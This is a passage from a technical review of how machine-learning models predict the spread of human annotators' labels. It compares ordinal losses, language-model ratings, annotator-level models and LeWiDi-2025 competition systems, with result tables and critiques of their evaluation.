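L = −Σ d(r,k)^1.5 log(1 − Q(k)), summed over all ratings k

Here d is the distance between two ratings. Benito-Santos and Ghajari treated ratings as further apart if more of the dataset's votes lay between them. After training, they applied temperature scaling.

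With two labels one step apart, the ordinal log-loss is the same as cross-entropy. With more labels, the prediction that minimizes it generally differs from the vote split. For ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale with equal steps, the best prediction under this loss is (0.06, 0.27, 0.34, 0.27, 0.06), which puts the most probability on the rating furthest from any vote. The middle rating gets the most because it is two steps from every vote, while each end is four steps from half of them. Temperature scaling can't undo this, since it never changes how the labels rank by probability.

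The table gives the results on test pairs. The distance is a Wasserstein distance with the same unequal steps, and the error is the root mean squared error of the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Distance, most disputed third | Distance, all pairs | Error, most disputed third | Error, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on an older benchmark of averages | 0.0493 | 0.0335 | 0.136 | 0.120 |
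| Regression with added spread | 0.0481 | 0.0311 | 0.133 | 0.114 |
| Ordinal log-loss | 0.0564 | 0.0342 | 0.135 | 0.118 |
| Ordinal log-loss with temperature scaling | 0.0486 | 0.0296 | 0.112 | 0.114 |

The scaled ordinal model had the lowest overall distance, 12 per cent below that of the older benchmark's model. Almost none of the gain was on the pairs that people disputed most, where either method reduced the distance by only 1 to 2 per cent. The ordinal model estimated the average rating of those pairs better, but its predicted distributions were no closer to people's than plain regression's were.

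Even these gains rely on information that a working system would lack. Benito-Santos and Ghajari fitted a separate σ or temperature for each combination of majority rating and level of agreement, then used the test pairs' own ratings to choose which one to apply, so the method had partial information about both the answer and the disagreement. They acknowledge that a deployed system wouldn't know the level of agreement, and suggest predicting it with a second model or using one temperature for everything. A single temperature would be easy to test on the existing networks, and would show how much of the 12 per cent remains.

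The study also does not include a model trained with ordinary soft-label cross-entropy, which is lowest when the prediction matches the vote split, even if the split has two peaks. With only six possible ratings, there is little reason to assume the distribution has a particular shape. A normal curve or similar formula is more useful for a slider with a hundred positions, where a handful of ratings leaves most positions empty.

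### Ratings from language models

A developer could ask a large language model for a rating many times and use the spread of its answers instead of training a regression model. Kamath and colleagues tried this with eight reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model received the same guide to the scale as the human participants and rated every ProbCOPA inference 30 times.

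The models' ratings mostly agreed with people's on inferences that people found very likely or very unlikely. The models seldom gave ratings near the middle of the scale, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. Their repeated answers also varied far less than people's. Gemini 3's ratings were less spread out than the human ratings on each of the 210 items.

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. When 30 new participants rated a sample of 30 items, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the originals, and the new ratings were about as spread out as the old ones. With nearly 30 ratings per item, the average ratings are far more stable than those in the SNLI likelihood data.

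Several attempts to make the models' ratings more varied did not fully succeed. At higher temperatures, some models began to produce endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Asking a model to answer as different personas had little effect, and more reasoning didn't significantly change the median rating of any item in the sample. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distribution closer to the human one, but the ratings of two groups of people still matched each other much more closely.

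Gemini 3 tended to write longer reasoning for items on which human ratings were more spread out (rank correlation 0.50). A developer might use reasoning length as one input to a model that predicts disagreement, though most of the other models showed a weaker relationship.

These results come from repeatedly asking models "how likely is this?", and nothing in a language model's training requires its answers to vary as people's do. Kamath and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate how a hundred people's ratings would be distributed. A model could give the same likelihood every time and still correctly predict that people would disagree. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

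## Predicting each annotator and adding up the votes

Soft-label training and the other methods so far give an item one predicted distribution, whoever its annotators are. A developer can instead predict how each annotator would label the item and combine the results. If a model gives annotator a the probability q_a(k) of choosing label k, the predicted distribution for n annotators is the average:

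Q(k) = (1/n) Σ_a q_a(k)

Some systems count each annotator's most probable label as a vote. Suppose a model gives three annotators probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 of finding a reply ironic. The average is 0.7, but "ironic" is the most probable label for all three, so counting gives a unanimous vote. Counting is reliable only when the model is nearly certain of each person's label.

The model also has to distinguish one annotator from another. Some networks have a separate output for each annotator. Others learn an embedding (a list of numbers) for each annotator and combine it with the item's embedding. Xu and Jurgens describe this second approach as treating disagreement as systematic behaviour instead of noise around a true label. With a large language model, the prompt can include the annotator's past labels. Modelling annotators separately doesn't guarantee a better distribution. Kurniawan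 and colleagues compared 14 training methods, and neither of the two that modelled annotators separately finished in the top three.

### Two groups behind one split

Suppose half the annotators belong to group A and half to group B. Everyone in group A finds one reply ironic and a second reply sincere, and everyone in group B thinks the opposite. The votes on each reply split 50–50. A model that predicts (0.5, 0.5) for each reply matches the human label distribution perfectly, but it would make the same prediction if the groups swapped sides, or if everyone had voted by coin toss. Its squared distance from either group's own votes is 0.5 on both replies. A model that knows which group an annotator belongs to could reduce that distance to zero.

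Bisharat and colleagues looked for this problem in EPIC, the irony dataset they also used to test calibration, because it records annotators' gender. Men called 32.3 per cent of texts ironic and women 30.4 per cent, but the men's majority vote differed from the women's on 26 per cent of texts. They scored one shared model against each group's vote shares, using the Brier score (lower is better).

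| Model | Men's votes | Women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label training | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| The same, calibrated to vote shares | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Soft-label training | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Soft-label training produced statistically significant gains over the calibrated model for both groups. The gap between the groups barely changed, going from 0.037 to 0.038. Bisharat and colleagues say this is because one shared model can't encode which group is right about a given comment.

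That explains why the model can't match both groups exactly, but not why it matches women less well. If 20 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women find a text ironic, a shared prediction of 0.4 is equally far from both. The team acknowledges that part of the gap may come from the sampling-noise floor, if women's votes were fewer or more divided. Subtracting each group's own floor would make the comparison fairer.

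The 26 per cent also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If 30 per cent of all people would call a text ironic and an analyst drew two panels of three at random, their majority votes would differ 34 per cent of the time, even with no difference between the groups. The rate over a whole dataset depends on how contested the texts are, but small panels could account for much of the 26 per cent. Shuffling the gender labels and counting again would give the chance rate for this dataset.

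An annotator-level model also lets a developer choose the mix of people. If 90 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B would object to a comment, then 60 per cent of an evenly mixed audience would object, but only 42 per cent of an audience that is four fifths group B. Jury learning, which Bisharat and colleagues describe but did not test, builds on this and lets the designer decide whose judgments the classifier follows, a decision that somebody then has to defend.

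### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Teams in LeWiDi-2025 could predict vote shares, individual annotators' labels, or both, so the two routes were tested on the same four datasets. These datasets differ greatly in how much a model can learn about each annotator.

| Dataset | Annotators | Average training labels per annotator | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo (irony) | 506 | 120 | 3,756 |
| CSC (sarcasm) | 872 | 29 | 704 |
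| Par (paraphrase) | 4 | 400 | 50 |
| VariErr NLI (inference) | 4 | 361 | 50 |

The organisers scored predicted vote shares with the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances. For individual predictions on irony and inference, they used the share of wrong labels. On the rating scales, they divided the size of the error by the length of the scale, so predicting 3 for someone who answered 1 on the scale from −5 to 5 gives an error of 0.2. The two baselines were random answers and the most frequent answer in the training data. The organisers treated systems as tied when a statistical test found no significant difference between their scores on the test items.

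### Opt-ICL

The overall winner on both tasks was Opt-ICL. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, built it from the pretrained 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, in four steps:

1. Train the model on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary between people or by chance. Each training text strings together examples with their answers, and only the answers count towards the loss. This teaches the model to pick up a pattern from the prompt.
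2. Continue the training on one competition dataset, with every training text made up of a single annotator's labels.
3. To predict a label, write a prompt with the task, the annotator's demographic details, as many of that person's past labels as fit into 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the new item. The average was 16 past labels for irony and about 30 for the other datasets. Read off the probability of every permitted answer and rescale so that they sum to 1.
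4. Average these probabilities over the people who rated the item.

Sorensen and Choi predicted an individual's answer on a rating scale with the median of the predicted distribution, which gives the lowest expected absolute error. For the vote shares on sarcasm and inference, they gave equal weight to the averaged probabilities and a count of each annotator's most likely answer, because this blend scored better on development data. The blend makes predictions sharper, which improves scores on both distances when votes are few, so the better score may not mean that it estimates opinion more accurately.

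They then removed one component at a time. The table gives the distance from the vote shares (lower is better).

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.20 | 0.449 |
| Only one past label in the prompt | 0.448 | 0.851 | 2.27 | 0.484 |
| No demographic details | 0.430 | 0.751 | 1.17 | 0.458 |
| No training on the competition dataset | 0.486 | 0.963 | 1.15 | 0.446 |
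| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.450 | 0.749 | 1.21 | 0.418 |

Including an annotator's past labels in the prompt improved predictions on every dataset. On paraphrase, the model did far better with these labels even though the prompt already identified the annotator and the model had trained on 400 labels from each of the four annotators. On irony and sarcasm, training on the dataset mattered more than including past labels.

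An annotator's past labels may help partly because thirty labelled examples show a model how people in general use a sarcasm scale, as well as how that annotator uses it. Filling the prompt with a different annotator's labels would separate the two effects without new training.

Annotators' demographic details made no significant difference on three datasets and a slight difference on the irony dataset. Leonardelli and colleagues report that another team, McMaster, improved a fine-tuned RoBERTa model by adding nationality and ethnicity. That model's input did not include the annotators' past labels, so the demographic details may have been a weak substitute for them.

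On the bigger datasets, a larger model didn't make up for the lack of training. An untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma got 31.2 per cent of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 28.9 per cent for Opt-ICL, though the two did equally well on paraphrase. The method is also slow, taking 23.5 hours on one processor to make the 18,693 irony predictions, or about 4.5 seconds each, with unoptimised code. A soft-label classifier needs only one short pass per item, however many people labelled it.

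### DeMeVa and its soft-label alternative

*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* describes the runner-up, which involved no training. The team gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past labels, asked it to predict that person's label on the new item, and counted the predictions. The team chose the ten examples either for similarity in meaning to the new item or to match the annotator's usual mix of labels. On sarcasm, matching the mix gave a distance of 0.792, compared with 0.840 for similar items. On irony, which has only two labels, the two methods were nearly equal (0.466 for similar items and 0.469 for matched labels).

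The choice of language model made a larger difference. With the same prompts, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 scored between 0.657 and 0.706 on irony, worse than the most-frequent baseline's 0.518. The team attributes these scores to poor support for some of the dataset's nine languages.

GPT-4o learned some of the annotators' individual habits. One paraphrase annotator gave 0 to unrelated questions where the others gave negative scores, and the models tended to copy this for that annotator while never predicting 0 for two colleagues who rarely used it. But the models predicted unanimous agreement too often. One post recalls when people could live for a day on small coins and the rupee was silver, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half the annotators found the reply ironic, though it has no surface markers of irony. The team suspects that the models rely on common sense, perhaps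 because of their training on human feedback. Counting a single answer per annotator could also produce false unanimity on its own, as it did for the three annotators with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

The same team fine-tuned RoBERTa directly on the vote shares, with no information about annotators. The best version averaged the predictions of two models, one trained to minimize the gaps between predicted and actual cumulative shares and the other to minimize absolute error.

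| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prediction per annotator | 0.792 | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.797 | 1.56 |

On sarcasm, with 5,628 training items, a small model given no information about individual annotators came within 0.005 of GPT-4o. On paraphrase, with only 400 training items, four votes per item and eleven possible ratings, it did much worse than GPT-4o. The team points out that scoring against four raw votes penalises smooth predictions that may be closer to wider opinion. Predicting individuals seems to help most when there are few annotators, each with a long record, and too few items to train a classifier.

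### Where small models won

Two teams with much smaller classifiers beat the large language models on some datasets. Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, fed a small BERT-type network with the text and a list of facts about the annotator, such as age and education, and averaged its predictions over annotators. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, entered only the inference task and did not model individuals at all. PromotionGo, which trained on absolute error and also ignored annotators' identities, entered only irony. (One passage in Leonardelli and colleagues' overview credits PromotionGo with first place on paraphrase, but the results tables place it on irony.)

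| Distance from vote shares | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.792 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.835 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| PromotionGo | 0.428 | – | – | – |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | – | – | – | 0.308 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.518 | 1.170 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

| Error on individual labels | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
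|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

The paraphrase and inference test sets have only 50 items each, so their rankings are imprecise. The organisers counted twinhter, DeMeVa and Opt-ICL as tied on the paraphrase vote shares even though their scores differed. But twinhter's lead in predicting individual labels was significant on both datasets.

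That lead may come from information that a real system would not have. In both datasets, annotators wrote a short reason for every label. Nguyen and Dang appended each annotator's reason to the item before the network predicted that annotator's label. They mention no exception for test items, so the network's test input may have included these reasons too. The reasons can reveal the label. For example, one annotator who rated two questions −1 explained that "The companies are different."

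Leonardelli and colleagues say that test items came without labels, but not whether they came without explanations. They credit explanations with improving results on both datasets. Opt-ICL used explanations only alongside past labels, and its prompt ended before the new rating, so it didn't see the explanation for the rating it was predicting. Explanations alone weren't enough, since a version of twinhter that received all four annotators' explanations but no annotator details scored only 2.04 on paraphrase. Still, until someone repeats the test without the explanations, twinhter's wins on these two datasets are weak evidence that small models predict people better.

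Staliūnaitė and Vlachos avoided this problem by having Llama 3 write the explanations. For each sentence pair, the model generated 128 explanations for the possible labels. A second model grouped those that implied one another, and the entropy across the groups (semantic entropy) measured how many incompatible readings the pair supports. Removing this measure raised the distance on development data from 0.37 to 0.54. Their system may have a different leak. They trained its text encoder on all of ChaosNLI, the source of the competition's inference items, so the encoder may have seen the hundred ChaosNLI votes for test items. On development data the system did best without the encoder, so any leak doesn't explain the whole result.

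### Better on individuals, better on the split?

Leonardelli and colleagues note that the top three systems all built their vote shares from individual predictions, and conclude that understanding annotators' behaviour improves the overall result. The irony results suggest a weaker connection between predicting individuals well and predicting vote shares well. PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL on irony without using annotator identities. DeMeVa predicted individuals slightly better than McMaster's RoBERTa model (0.300 against 0.311), but its predicted vote shares were further from the actual ones (0.469 against 0.439).

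*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* reports that prompting a language model repeatedly and averaging or voting over its answers helped consistently, whereas keeping only the best-rated answer did not. The team's system got 41.4 per cent of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for always giving the most frequent label. Yet its predicted vote shares were as close to the actual ones as DeMeVa's, at a distance of 0.466, so a model can estimate how many people will find a reply ironic even when it is poor at predicting which ones will.

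Scores on vote shares in this competition favour systems that predict individual annotators, even over models that estimate the population's opinion equally well. Opt-ICL averaged its predictions for the people who had rated each test item. In the example of two groups with opposite views, suppose five annotators drawn at random vote on a reply. A model that correctly predicts 50–50 for the population has an average Manhattan distance of 0.375 from their votes, because a panel of five never splits evenly. A model given the identities of the five can score zero, which is below the sampling-noise floor for a model that predicts the population.

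### Asking a language model how people would vote

A project without annotator records can prompt an untuned language model to estimate what share of people would choose a label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and three yes-or-no versions of GoEmotions. They used models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and gave each one the annotators' guidelines.

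Asking a model for the share directly worked much better than asking it for the likely majority label ten times and counting the answers. On random samples, the stated share was closer to the votes in 92.5 per cent of matched comparisons. This fits ProbCOPA's finding that a model's repeated answers vary less than people's.

Ni and colleagues then compared three kinds of reasoning. In the first two, conventional chatbots trained on human feedback answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought). The third used DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, which learned to reason at length through rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The table shows the absolute error in the predicted share, averaged over the five tasks and, for the language models, also over five model sizes. The prompts contained no worked examples.

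| Method | Random items | Highly divided items |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, immediate answer | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| Chatbot, chain of thought | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| R1-type reasoning | 0.228 | 0.246 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.184 | 0.175 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that R1-type reasoning significantly harms the prediction of disagreement when people are strongly divided. Across all settings, R1-type models beat the chatbots in only 18 per cent of comparisons on divided items, but they had the smaller error in 62 per cent on random items, which was also statistically significant. Forcing the R1-type models to reason for longer reduced the error on random items but made no significant difference on divided ones.

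A model can do well on the divided items without understanding them. The team selected items on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so a model that always answered "50 per cent" would never be off by more than 0.167, which is better than any average in the right-hand column. Because hedging improves scores on this test, the poor result for R1-type reasoning may mainly mean that it makes models hedge less. The evidence that chain of thought helps chatbots is stronger, because the advantage appeared on both kinds of item.

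A close reading of 40 examples suggests why the R1-type models commit to a single label. In 85 per cent of cases, they reasoned as if everyone would apply the guideline the same way, while the chatbots considered people with different backgrounds. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more than predictions of the split. Worked examples improved results on hate speech but worsened them on chatbot preferences.

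The fine-tuned DeBERTa model, far smaller than the others, had the lowest average error on both kinds of item, but it needed thousands of items with several votes each. The language models did better on random chatbot preferences and on divided hate speech, so they're a reasonable choice for a new task with no votes.

These language models all date from early 2025 or before, but results from 2026 still suggest that models only partly match human disagreement. In the cyberbullying study, GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen3.6-27B's confidence in their severity grades correlated only weakly with annotators' disagreement, with rank correlations of −0.10 and 0.15. Bisharat and colleagues measured confidence from next-word probabilities and did not ask either model to estimate the split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined how often a model's label changes when the prompt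 changes. Labels from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS models varied more on texts that human coders had disagreed about, but Mistral's varied less. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a similar result from Kulmizev and colleagues, in which distributions from language models partly matched human disagreement and differed between models. These studies don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would estimate the split if asked directly.

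### Annotators the model has never seen

Predicting individual annotators requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person to reveal a pattern. Many datasets, including the Instagram corpus, keep only the label counts, so Bisharat and colleagues had to use EPIC for their group comparison. Large pools of annotators are difficult to model even when their identities are recorded. On the sarcasm dataset, which had 872 annotators and little information about them, twinhter's network was further from the vote shares with annotator details (a distance of 0.86) than without them (0.835).

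Every annotator in the LeWiDi-2025 test sets had also appeared in training. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore didn't test how well models predict the labels of people absent from the training data, who make up nearly all of a deployed system's audience. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluation framework that scores models on individuals and distinguishes annotators from users. Opt-ICL could in principle adapt to a new person through the prompt, but only after that person had labelled some examples.

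The best use of annotator-level models may be to fill in missing votes, which the competition also did not test. On MultiPICo, a model could predict the labels of all 506 annotators for every reply and average them, which would remove the noise from having only about five votes. Averaging would not remove errors that the predictions share, such as GPT-4o's tendency to predict agreement. An evaluator could test whether using all 506 annotators helps by hiding one vote per reply, predicting the split from the averaged labels, and comparing the Brier score of those predictions on the hidden votes with that of an ordinary soft-label classifier.
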